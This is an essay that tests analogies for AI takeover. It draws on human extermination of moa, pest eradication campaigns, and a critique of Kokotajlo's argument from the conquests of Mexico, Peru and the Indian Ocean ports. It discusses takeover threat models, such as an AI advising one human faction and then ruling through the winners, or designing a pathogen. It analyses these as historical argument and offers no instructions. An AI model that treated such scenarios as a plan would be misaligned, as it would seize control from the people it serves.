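The moa of New Zealand, flightless birds the largest of which weighed well over 200 kilograms, died out recently enough for scientists to date their extinction closely. According to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014), Polynesian settlers on the South Island began hunting them after about 1314, and the last birds had probably died by 1425.

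Richard Holdaway and colleagues combined the dates with genetic evidence on the size of the founding group. They reported in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014) that the human population could not have passed 2,000, or about one person per hundred square kilometres, before moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), a news release on the same work, puts the population at 2,500 at most by the time moa were completely extinct.

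The settlers had no metal or guns. They hunted moa and cleared the forest. Because they could also live on fish and seals, a shortage of moa did not reduce their numbers as it would have reduced those of a predator that ate only moa. Moa lived long and had few young, and Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa* adds that the birds had never faced a predator as efficient as a human.

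This bears on the North American dispute, because if one person per hundred square kilometres is enough to wipe out large animals, people could have caused the decline there while their own numbers stayed low and flat. A search for a correlation between the two would then miss the human role. Holdaway and colleagues were cautious about other places, and called moa the only large animals of the period that people clearly drove extinct. But *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife, finds overwhelming evidence that overexploitation was the leading cause of extinctions in Madagascar and across the Pacific islands. It also attributes the loss of Steller's sea cow, a several-tonne relative of the manatee, to hunting. Europeans first described the sea cow in 1741, and it was extinct within about 27 years.

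### Who now takes up the room

The total weight of living mammals shows how far people control the land better than extinction counts do, because those include only species that have died out completely. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, a 2023 census led by Lior Greenspoon at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and people about 390 million. Whales and other marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, and wild land mammals roughly 20 million, which is about 2% of the weight of all mammals on land.

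Wild mammals now weigh far less in total than people and domesticated mammals, but most of that difference has arisen since the 1850s. At that time, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). The wild total has since fallen by about 70%, while the total for people and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

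These figures are rough. A rival method, which scales up from local counts, gives 55 million tonnes for 158 wild species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, call the population sizes behind that estimate unreasonably high, but livestock would weigh eleven times as much as even that total. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that estimates for the world before humans are much less certain. Our World in Data, a research website, puts wild land mammals at 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. If those figures are right, hunters removed a quarter of the weight, and most of the rest disappeared after people began farming. That fits the view that human power comes largely from accumulated culture.

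Choosing mammals also exaggerates human dominance over other animals. People can eat, fence in or shoot most mammals, and a census of insects would show far less dominance.

### Eradicating the screwworm

Humans have also set out to eliminate a species. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. It is small and breeds fast, and a female can lay several hundred eggs, so killing the flies one at a time would not eliminate it. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, saw that the species was vulnerable because a female usually mates only once, so she leaves no young if her mate is sterile.

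Suppose an area holds a million wild females and a million wild males, and a factory releases two million sterile males in every generation. Sterile males then outnumber fertile ones by two to one, so only a third of the females produce young. If each of those females replaces herself, the next generation has about 333,000 females. The ratio is then six to one, and the generation after that has about 48,000 females. The next two have about 1,100 and fewer than one. Unlike most methods of killing, which get harder as the targets become scarce, this one gets easier.

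The method cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. Programmes in the United States, Mexico and Central America then pushed the fly south, and in the early 2000s a barrier of sterile flies in Panama confined it mainly to South America and some Caribbean islands. This took half a century, cooperation among many governments, and a factory in Mexico that could produce about 500 million flies a week. In 2023 the fly began spreading north through Central America again, and it reached Mexico the following year. Eliminating the screwworm from a region therefore required a discovery about its mating habits, a lot of money and continuing vigilance, and could still be reversed.

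### Emus, rats and mosquitoes

The best-known human failure to control another species is the Emu War. In November 1932, farmers in the Campion district of Western Australia complained that some 20,000 emus were ruining their wheat, and the army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two soldiers, two Lewis machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered into small groups at the first shots and outran a truck over rough ground. The army had withdrawn by mid-December. Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, but the ratio of exactly ten rounds per bird makes his figures suspect.

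Only three men with two machine guns took part, so this was a small effort, though people tell the story as a defeat for human intelligence. When the government paid a bounty instead, hunters claimed bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. Emus still survived on the mainland, and farmers came to rely on fences, which kept the birds off the wheat without anyone having to kill them all. Emus also lived on Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island when Europeans arrived. All three populations died out in the nineteenth century, although nobody used machine guns against them. Hunters could reach every part of a small island, and no birds could walk in from elsewhere to replace the dead.

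Rats have also been easier to eradicate on islands. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poisoned bait over the rat-infested parts of South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic, and in 2018 surveyors declared it free of rats. No large mainland city has eradicated its rats. The Canadian province of Alberta stays almost free of them, but it has patrolled its border since the 1950s, when rats were only beginning to arrive, and keeping out newcomers is much easier than removing a settled population.

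The World Health Organization ran a campaign from 1955 to 1969 to eradicate malaria, largely by spraying houses with DDT to kill the mosquitoes that carry it. Several regions got rid of the disease. In others, mosquitoes evolved resistance and money ran short. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Brazil had already eliminated an African malaria mosquito from the country by 1940, about ten years after it turned up there. That mosquito had spread over only part of the north-east and bred mostly in sunlit pools near houses, where inspectors could find it. The United States ended malaria transmission, which was what people there wanted, without eliminating its native mosquitoes.

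Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but "they do not rule gnats" and have no obviously greater control over the environment. The second point is doubtful, because elephants break trees and keep woodland open on a scale that gnats can't match. But they do this because of their size and appetite, so the example still counts against intelligence as a source of power. It counts less against the claim about humans, because elephants have no way to use their intelligence to trap gnats and no reason to want to.

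### Why some species go and others stay

Breeding rate explains more of these outcomes than anything else. In a simple example, two populations each have 10,000 animals, the most their habitats can feed. With room to grow, the slow breeders can increase by 5% a year, about as fast as elephants, and the fast breeders can quadruple in a year. Hunters then kill an extra tenth of each population every year.

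The slow breeders' population shrinks by 5.5% each year (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). About 590 are left after 50 years, about 35 after 100 years, and two after 150 years. The fast breeders drop to 9,000 but could grow to 36,000 by the next season, so they fill the habitat again and the hunting makes no lasting difference.

A population that can multiply by λ in a year can survive an extra yearly death rate of up to 1 − 1/λ, which is just under 5% for the slow breeders and 75% for the fast ones. If a campaign suddenly kills 99% of the fast breeders and then kills only a tenth each year, the hundred survivors fill the habitat again within four years. A hundred slow breeders would need more than 90 years to do the same, even if nobody hunted them.

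The calculation is less simple for real animals, since deaths from hunting may replace deaths from hunger, and hunters may give up when animals get hard to find. But it shows why a few people could wipe out the moa without much effort. It also explains the bias towards large species, which generally breed slowly. Large animals also yield more meat per kill and are easier to find. The bias continues today. In the dry forest of north-eastern Brazil, the average site has lost 77% of its medium and large mammals by weight, and *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* found that the large species had the greatest losses.

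A species' range and habitat also affect its chances of survival. A species with one small home, like the King Island emu, has nowhere left when people reach it. A species that depends on one kind of place is vulnerable even if it is small and numerous. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in North America, but they laid a single egg at a time and nested in enormous colonies, which hunters located by telegraph and reached by rail. The last one died in 1914. Coyotes were more adaptable. The US government poisoned and trapped them alongside wolves for decades. Wolves vanished from almost all of the country outside Alaska, but coyotes, which breed younger and can live on mice, fruit or rubbish, spread into places where they had never lived.

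Effort matters too, but less than one might expect. Screwworms were a harder target than emus in every biological respect, yet people removed them from half a continent because ranchers were losing fortunes. Nobody has spent as much on emus. A failed campaign shows a limit of human power only if people tried hard, so the malaria programme is good evidence of such a limit and the Emu War is poor evidence.

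These variables don't include the weaker party's intelligence. Intelligent animals tend to be large and slow to breed, so humans have harmed elephants and great apes much more than they have harmed gnats.

### Attack, neglect and coexistence

People did not set out to destroy most of the species they have eliminated, and some species they attacked deliberately have survived. Settlers ate moa and burned the forest, but there is no evidence that anybody wanted the birds gone. New Zealand sheep farmers accused the kea, a mountain parrot, of wounding their animals, and bounty hunters killed perhaps 150,000 of them over about a century. The kea is endangered but survives, and *Ancient and Contemporary DNA Reveal a Pre-Human Decline but No Population Bottleneck* found no genetic trace of the reported cull of the late 1800s. Mountains give the birds places to live that hunters seldom visit.

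Some critics of the AI argument say that rival species usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, probably because rodents are easier to catch there. People look after bees, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. The critics argue that if catastrophe is rare across all these relationships, it should also be rare between people and an AI.

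This is probably right as a count of relationships, but most of those relationships involve no conflict. The relevant cases are species that had something people wanted, such as meat or land. Of the 57 species of plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more, 46 are extinct.

The three labels also don't show what happens to the weaker party. Clearing a forest counts as indifference towards nearly everything that lives in it, even though it destroys their habitat. Cattle count as partners in a mutualism, and there are vastly more of them than there ever were of aurochs, their wild ancestor. But the last aurochs died in Poland in 1627, and people decide when each cow breeds and dies. In the terms used here, people have eliminated the species in the wild and control it everywhere else.

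Avoidance has a firmer basis in theory. A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* defends it with the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why stags and other animals often settle contests without a serious fight. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. Hawks fight for it and doves give way. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that does harm C. If C is greater than V, the share of hawks in the population settles at V/C, so if the harm is five times the value of the prize, one animal in five is a hawk. If C is smaller than V, every animal ends up a hawk.

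In this model, each side holds back only to avoid injury. A hunter who killed a moa ran little risk and gained a lot of meat, so the model predicts that he would keep hunting. The comment also argues that a less intelligent party can win by showing that it cannot back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. This is sound, but it works only if the other driver sees it happen and has something to lose in a crash. A moa could not show a hunter that it was unable to back down, or make the fight dangerous for him.

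Defenders of the hopeful view also argue that greater ability makes it easier both to avoid a rival and to destroy it, and so favours neither. Human ability has grown enormously since 1850, and for most of that time wild mammals declined because people used their new abilities to farm more land. In Europe, however, beavers and bison have each multiplied more than 160-fold since the early 1960s and grey wolves about 19-fold, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater public tolerance. Europeans are no less able to kill wolves than they were before, so the animals recovered because people let them. Both trends therefore support the claim that a large gap in intelligence gives decisive power, and they show how much the outcome then depends on what the stronger party wants.

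### Where humans fall on the same scale

In body size and breeding rate, people resemble the species that lost out to humans. Women take at least a dozen years to mature and usually bear one child at a time, and even the fastest-growing countries have seldom grown by more than 4% a year through births. By the formula above, an extra yearly death rate of just under 4% would stop a population growing at that rate from growing, and a higher death rate would shrink it for as long as that death rate lasted.

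A large population protects a species mainly by increasing the effort needed to wipe it out. The human population grew from about 600 million in 1700 to more than eight billion in 2023, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. If an extra tenth of humanity died every year and the rest bred as fast as they could, the last person would die after about 345 years, compared with about 160 years for the 10,000 slow breeders in the example. A population 800,000 times as large lasts only about twice as long because losing a steady percentage each year quickly shrinks a population of any size. But the first year alone would require some 800 million extra deaths, far more than any war or epidemic has caused.

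Humanity's strongest advantage is its range. People live on every continent and in nearly every climate, so an attacker could not wipe them out on a single island, as happened to the emus of King Island. But unlike emus, which foraged for themselves, most people now depend on food, fuel and medicine that others produce far away. City dwellers rely on a few places that an enemy could locate, much as passenger pigeons ranged widely but nested in a few places that hunters could find.

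People also respond to danger in a way no other species can, by inventing defences. Mosquitoes overcame DDT because a few of them happened to resist it and their descendants replaced the rest within a few years. Humans would take centuries to evolve a defence, but when a new coronavirus spread in 2020, laboratories had working vaccines within a year. Learning gives humans much of the protection that fast breeding gives insects, as long as people recognise the threat and have time to organise.

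Moa could not warn one another about spears, and emus could not obtain Lewis guns or get help from other species. The animal record therefore does not show how well sharing warnings, obtaining weapons and seeking allies would work against a more intelligent opponent.

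## Checking the conquest analogy: Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

When Spaniards invaded Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, the people there warned their neighbours, captured weapons and looked for allies, but Spain still came to rule them. The local people were as intelligent as the invaders, so any lead the Spaniards had was in knowledge.

In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo drew on these conquests to argue, as a lesson about AI, that one party could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Some people he respected, including Katja Grace, thought otherwise. His examples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Each man commanded a tiny share of the world's resources, had a lot to learn about the region when he arrived and quarrelled with his own side.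 Each had technology and strategy that were "better but not that much better" than his opponents'.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small AI taking over in mildly favourable circumstances is more plausible than people tend to think. It might advise one human faction against the others and end up ruling through the winners. It would not need swarms of self-replicating robots or the power to persuade anyone of anything.

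He based the post on Wikipedia articles and said he was not a historian. He later read several histories and kept his conclusion. But some of his details are wrong, and correcting a few of them affects the argument.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés reached Yucatán early in 1519 and landed near modern Veracruz in April, with about 500 men and 16 horses. He was heading for Tenochtitlan, an island city of some 200,000 people and the capital of the Mexica, commonly called the Aztecs. According to Davíd Carrasco, a historian of religion, the city was the centre of a tributary empire of more than four hundred cities and towns. People in many of them resented the tribute.

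Cortés had sailed without the Cuban governor's permission, and in July he scuttled his ships so that his men could not turn back. Kokotajlo infers from this that the expedition was cut off from resupply. But the historian Camilla Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Cortés had sent one ship to Spain with news of what he had found, because he knew he would need men and supplies. He also left a garrison at Veracruz to receive them.

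On the way inland, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent enemy of the Aztecs whom the Aztecs had never conquered. After a few weeks of fighting in September 1519, they allied with the Spaniards, and thousands of their warriors marched into Tenochtitlan with Cortés that November. Kokotajlo's summary mistakenly describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs, and it dates the alliance to 1520 instead of 1519.

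Cortés claimed that he arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, within a week or so and ruled through him for months. Townsend finds this hard to believe. Five hundred men who relied on the city for every meal could hardly have held its ruler without causing chaos, and Cortés told nobody outside Mexico about it for five months. She thinks the arrest probably came in April 1520, when Pánfilo de Narváez landed with an army sent by the governor of Cuba to seize Cortés. Cortés had a legal reason to date it earlier. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so if Moctezuma had already submitted, the later resistance was treason. The story that a handful of men took over an empire by seizing its ruler therefore rests largely on a letter by Cortés, who needed it for his legal case.

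Cortés defeated Narváez and took over his men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards Cortés had left in the capital massacred dancers at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and each side blamed the other. At the end of June 1520, the Spaniards fled along the causeways by night. Townsend estimates that they lost 400 to 600 men, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

The second attempt was a siege that lasted from May 1521 until the city surrendered on 13 August. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The totals for indigenous forces go back to chroniclers, and nobody can check them. But even at the lowest figure, only about one besieger in 80 was Spanish. If Cortés had lost at least 400 men and still had 1,000, at least 900 of those 1,000 had arrived after he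 did.

### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca empire stretched along the Andes and had perhaps ten million people. Pizarro marched into it in 1532 with 168 men, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar. On 16 November Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men were hiding in the buildings around the square. They rushed out, killed thousands of people and captured Atahualpa, and no Spaniard died. Men with swords and lances, many on horseback, did most of the killing. Kokotajlo attributes it to a volley of gunfire, but Pizarro had only about a dozen handguns and a few small cannon. An Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby and did not intervene.

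Atahualpa paid a huge ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him in July 1533 and then advanced on Cuzco, the capital. Atahualpa's generals fought them, though Kokotajlo describes some of the Inca generals as their allies. The Spaniards' allies were Huáscar's supporters and peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca. The Spaniards took Cuzco in November and put Manco Inca, another of Atahualpa's brothers, on the throne.

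Manco rebelled in 1536. For most of a year his army besieged about 190 Spaniards and their Andean allies in Cuzco, while other Inca troops wiped out four columns of reinforcements. By then the Incas were capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, according to a history by the archaeologist R. Alan Covey, one of eight reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024). But Manco could not retake the capital, and he withdrew to Vilcabamba, in forested mountains to the north-west. An Inca state held out there until 1572, forty years after the Spaniards had captured the emperor Atahualpa in a single afternoon.

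### The Indian Ocean, 1506–1515

Portuguese ships first reached India in 1498. Albuquerque planned to seize the ports that controlled the region's sea trade, to cut out the merchants who carried spices to Europe through the Middle East. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers.

Albuquerque never completed the plan, though Kokotajlo writes that he had done so by 1513. He took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507 but lost it when several of his captains deserted. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, early in 1510, lost it to the Sultan of Bijapur within three months and won it back in November. In August 1511 he captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. In 1513 he attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed. He recovered Hormuz in 1515 and died that December. Portugal never held Aden for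 long, so it could not close the Red Sea, and spices later reached Europe by that route again.

This was still a remarkable record against wealthy states that had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than the Portuguese. The Portuguese had better ships and local help. A Hindu sea captain named Timoji, for example, suggested the attack on Goa and supplied men for it.

### Weapons, horses and experience

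Townsend thinks technology decided the war in Mexico. Crossbow bolts and bullets went through the Mexica's cotton armour, while their arrows mostly failed to pierce steel. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. In 1521 Cortés fought for several weeks on the way back to Tenochtitlan before he lost a man. During the siege, his sailing vessels cleared the lake of canoes. But these advantages depended on open ground. On at least two occasions, warriors ambushed and killed more than forty Spaniards in narrow gorges.

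On her view, the gap was much larger than Kokotajlo allows. Steel and cavalry were old in Europe and Asia, but nobody in the Americas had either, so the invaders had the benefit of a few thousand years of metalworking and horse breeding that their opponents lacked. The conquest of Mexico is therefore weak evidence for what a slight lead can do, though it better supports the more general claim that a large lead in knowledge helps.

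Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that weapons explain much less. According to a SuperSummary study guide, he accepts that they mattered but calls the claim that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth". A reviewer in Times Higher Education complained in 2004 that he sometimes attacks straw men. But his view is closer to Townsend's than it sounds. According to the news outlet ICT, he counts Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with disease and local rivalries.

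The political scientist Jason Sharman also plays down European military power. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that expeditions overseas lacked the innovations that transformed warfare within Europe. He thinks that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded mainly by finding local support and deferring to rulers too strong to fight. He is probably right about massed musketeers and large state armies, which Cortés did not have. But horses and steel swords were not recent innovations, so his argument does not count against Townsend's main evidence.

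Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. He infers that the Spaniards had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy as well as equipment. He attributes their skill in both to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades.

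However, the thought experiment removes more than Spanish cunning. The 500 warriors would also have had no ships bringing more men and horses, and no distant king in whose name to negotiate. Kokotajlo himself says that the claim to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. The Mexica and the Incas were also experienced conquerors who had built their empires by mixing threats, bargains and force, but they lacked knowledge of these particular enemies. Pizarro knew how Cortés had beaten an emperor, while Atahualpa, as far as anyone can tell, had never heard of Mexico.

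In Townsend's account, the Mexica recognised the technological gap almost at once and responded to it sensibly. They understood fairly well why they lost the war, except for the part disease played. The story that they took Cortés for a returning god is mostly a later invention. Townsend notes that Cortés never claimed it in his letters, and that the full legend of Quetzalcoatl's return appeared only decades after the conquest. The Mexica did call the newcomers *teotl*, but the word could mean a god, a strange and powerful being, or a person who played a god in a ceremony.

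### Allies with aims of their own

If only one besieger in 80 was Spanish, Tenochtitlan fell in a war between two huge indigenous coalitions, one of which included some Spaniards, rather than to a thousand men who defeated an empire. Restall reports that many indigenous people also saw it as a civil war, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

The allies had their own reasons to fight. In Stefan Rinke's history, as Dyck describes it, the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful against the Mexica, and life later improved for some of these peoples, at least for a while. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because it was often the local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. Dyck also reviews a book by three historians who call the conquest of Guatemala at least as much an indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one.

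Fear also played a part in these alliances. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. Townsend argues that technology kept the allies loyal, because they saw that their families could not survive Spanish raids and that the Spaniards could bring more men across the sea. If she is right, allies and weapons were not separate causes of the conquest, because the weapons helped to win the allies.

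The Spaniards fought one another constantly, and Kokotajlo was most surprised that no Tlaxcalan ruler played them off against each other and ended up in control. He thinks cunning explains only a small part of this. Reinforcements probably explain more. A Spaniard who fell out with Cortés could sail home or join another captain, and more Spaniards kept arriving whoever won. Because no Tlaxcalan army could reach Seville, even a disastrous defeat in Mexico would not have put the Spaniards' home at risk, whereas Tenochtitlan could lose everything in one summer.

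Kokotajlo's argument therefore needs rewording, because a small force did not beat a large one by itself in either Mexico or Peru. A small group made itself indispensable to a coalition that was already strong enough to win, and then took control after the victory. This is less impressive than conquering an empire with 500 men, but it resembles his own scenario of an AI that advises one human faction against another. Like the Spaniards, the AI would need a rivalry bitter enough that one side would accept help from a stranger it had reason to fear.

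### Smallpox

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, apparently with Narváez's expedition, and struck Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor, and perhaps a third of the city's people. In Peru an epidemic, which many historians think was smallpox, probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, before Pizarro's invasion. Huayna Capac's sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

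Several readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that disease, not skill, brought down both empires. According to a summary of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* on the military-history site StrategyPage, disease was more decisive in the Americas than military superiority. Townsend disagrees, because the epidemic weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as the Mexica.

Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans and entered the capital before anyone there had smallpox, so the epidemic cannot explain how he got that far. But he lost the city before the epidemic struck it, and won only afterwards. By then he also had more Spaniards, more allies and a fleet on the lake, so nobody can say how much the disease contributed to his victory.

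Kokotajlo argued elsewhere that even if disease had cut indigenous strength by nine tenths, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. His critics replied that losing nine people in ten also destroys the chain of command and the harvest. Both sides start from the wrong numbers. The indigenous population fell by something like nine tenths, but over about a century and through many epidemics. The attackers at Tenochtitlan were never outnumbered 10,000 to one, because most of them were indigenous too.

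He also asked why the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people, did not allow small bands of adventurers to take over kingdoms there. This is a good reason to think that an epidemic alone is not enough for outsiders to take power. But the Black Death killed Europeans and their neighbours alike, whereas most adult Spaniards had survived smallpox as children and were immune, so they stayed well while the people around them fell ill.

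That protection helped Spain most after the war. As one epidemic followed another, the allies who had outnumbered the Spaniards by 80 to one or more lost much of their power to bargain or revolt, while settlers kept coming. The Spaniards gained the control they had sought, but they had not wanted this catastrophe, which harmed their own interests because they meant to live off indigenous tribute and labour.

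The Spaniards did not understand the smallpox epidemic any better than its victims did. Nobody in 1520 knew what a virus was, and the Franciscan friar Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, listed smallpox as the first of ten plagues with which God had punished Mexico. The Spaniards' advantage was immunity, which they had because they came from a part of the world where the disease was common. Smallpox in the Americas shows how much damage a pathogen can do to people with no immunity, as do twentieth-century epidemics among newly contacted peoples, but it is not an example of one side winning because it understood more. An AI that could design a pathogen would have a kind of power no conquistador had, but the evidence for that would have to come from biology.

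### Empires or ports

Kokotajlo's best reply to the argument from disease is that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Albuquerque had no civil war to exploit either. If a small force could beat wealthy, well-armed states without either kind of luck, then skill and moderately better technology must matter a lot.

One objection is that Albuquerque took ports, not empires. Holding a harbour with a fort and a fleet is much easier than ruling millions of people inland, and the Sultan of Bijapur kept the rest of his kingdom after he lost Goa. Malacca is a partial exception, because it was a city-state with far more people than Albuquerque had soldiers, and its sultan lost his capital for good. But he escaped, and his family founded a new state further south. Kokotajlo replies that Europeans did later conquer India. That happened two and a half centuries after Albuquerque, so it is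 a poor example of a quick conquest.

Sharman reads the same record as evidence of European weakness. According to the publisher's summary on the London Review Bookshop site, he thinks Europeans gained supremacy at sea by default, because the large Asian states cared about land and were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea. This is only partly true, since Egypt and Gujarat sent a fleet against the Portuguese, who destroyed it off Diu in 1509. But the Portuguese could lose where a strong state chose to defend its coast. Chinese fleets defeated them off Guangdong in 1521 and 1522. In the 1550s they settled at Macau with the permission of Chinese officials and paid rent.

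Albuquerque's career therefore supports a narrower claim than Kokotajlo's. A lead in one kind of technology let a small force control the places where that technology mattered most, but the lead helped very little a few miles inland.

### Where the same lead brought no quick conquest

Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his examples. He wrote that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed. After writing about Cortés and Pizarro, he had predicted that he would find a similar story from about the same time, and he found Albuquerque the same morning. The successful prediction is some evidence in his favor. But he was looking for a third success, and a search like that would miss failures. He was also wrong to think that the conquistadors had few failures.

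Two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors at Champotón killed about half of a Spanish party of some 110 men, who had the same sort of weapons as his. Narváez, after losing to Cortés, took an expedition to Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He died during the expedition, and about half of his men returned, with nothing. The Welsers, a German banking house, governed Venezuela from 1528 until they lost it in 1556, a venture Dyck calls short-lived. The Spaniards began their conquest of the Maya in Yucatán in 1527 but did not take the last Maya kingdom, in the forests to the south, until 1697.

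The Mapuche of southern Chile held out even longer. Spaniards arrived in 1541 and founded towns on their land. In 1553 the Mapuche killed the governor, Pedro de Valdivia. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had learned how the Spaniards used horses while he was Valdivia's captive, and the Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. After another rising in 1598 they destroyed every Spanish city south of the Biobío River, and they stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s. They suffered epidemics too, but they had no emperor to capture and no capital or tribute system that an invader could take over, and the Incas had also failed to conquer them.

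The Norse had a similar lead in metal when they reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago. They had iron swords and axes and ocean-going ships, but they left, probably within a few years. In sagas written two centuries later, they leave because the inhabitants are hostile. The settlers may have numbered about a hundred, and Greenland, their nearest base, had at most a few thousand people. This is weak evidence about what the Norse could have done, because they may never have tried to conquer anyone, but it does show that better weapons achieve little without reinforcements.

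In tropical Africa, disease worked against the Europeans. A Portuguese army that marched up the Zambezi in the early 1570s lost most of its men, largely to illness, and turned back. Even in the early nineteenth century, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. Europeans mostly stayed on the coast until after 1850, when travellers began to take quinine regularly to prevent malaria. By 1914 they had claimed almost the whole continent.

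| Attempt | Invaders' weapons | Whom disease hit hardest | Local allies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Steel, horses, guns | Local people | Tens of thousands | Capital fell in just over two years |
| Peru, from 1532 | Steel, horses, guns | Local people | Many thousands | Last Inca state fell after 40 years |
| Goa and Malacca, 1510–11 | Better ships, but guns on both sides | Neither side | Some | Ports only |
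| Newfoundland, about 1000 | Iron | No known epidemic | None known | Norse withdrew |
| Southern Chile, from 1541 | Steel, horses, guns | Local people | Some | Mapuche independent until the 1880s |
| Zambezi valley, 1570s | Steel, guns | Invaders | Few | Portuguese turned back |

The invaders had a lead in weapons or ships in every row, so that lead cannot by itself explain why the outcomes differ. A large state fell quickly only where the invaders also had many allies and an immunity the defenders lacked. Six cases are too few to show which of these was essential, and Chile suggests that even both together can fail against people who have no political centre to seize.

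The stronger side can lose a battle through overconfidence and still win the war. On 22 January 1879, at Isandlwana in southern Africa, some 20,000 Zulus with spears and a few old guns overran a camp of about 1,800 soldiers in British service and killed more than 1,300 of them. But Britain sent reinforcements, and in July it defeated the Zulu army and burned the royal capital. The victory at Isandlwana didn't make the Zulus safe, just as the Spaniards' flight in 1520 didn't save Tenochtitlan. The Zulus and the Mexica would have had to win every time. Townsend concludes from this sort of asymmetry that some later expedition would have conquered the Aztecs if Cortés had failed.

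She may be right about the Aztecs, but a delay can change the outcome, because the weaker party may use it to catch up. The Mapuche learned to ride horses. Dutch traders had told Japan that an American fleet was coming before Commodore Perry's warships appeared in 1853. Japan signed unequal treaties, then spent the next half-century acquiring Western industry and weapons, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. HistoryNet argues that Japanese armies had matched European ones around 1600, so Japan had fallen behind only over the previous two centuries or so. The gap was still large by the 1850s, but it didn't lead to conquest.

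### A longer list of precedents

A catalogue posted online in January 2026, written with extensive help from an AI, gives many more precedents for thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong. Its further examples of takeover by a more capable party include the Normans, the Manchus, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks, Bismarck, Genghis Khan, Napoleon and Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in 2023 and reinstated within five days.

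Nearly every entry is a success, though Napoleon was eventually defeated, so the list is no guide to how often such attempts fail. For many of the individuals, the main evidence that they were more capable than their rivals is that they won, so explaining their victories by their ability is circular.

In some entries, the side with less general knowledge won. The Mongols of Genghis Khan's time had no cities and had only recently adopted writing, but they conquered much of northern China and Persia. The Manchus had far fewer people and much less accumulated learning than Ming China, but they took Beijing after Chinese rebels had overthrown the dynasty there and a Ming general had let them through the Great Wall. The Chinese and the Persians were the stronger party by the definition used here, at least in general knowledge, but they lost to opponents who were better at cavalry warfare or arrived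 at the right moment.

The Normans had no large lead of any kind in 1066. The armies at Hastings were probably about the same size, and the fight lasted most of a day. The English king, Harold, had just marched north to defeat a Norwegian invasion, then hurried back to face William of Normandy. If the winds had let William cross the Channel first, and fighting him had worn out Harold's army, the Norwegian invasion might be the one cited as a precedent.

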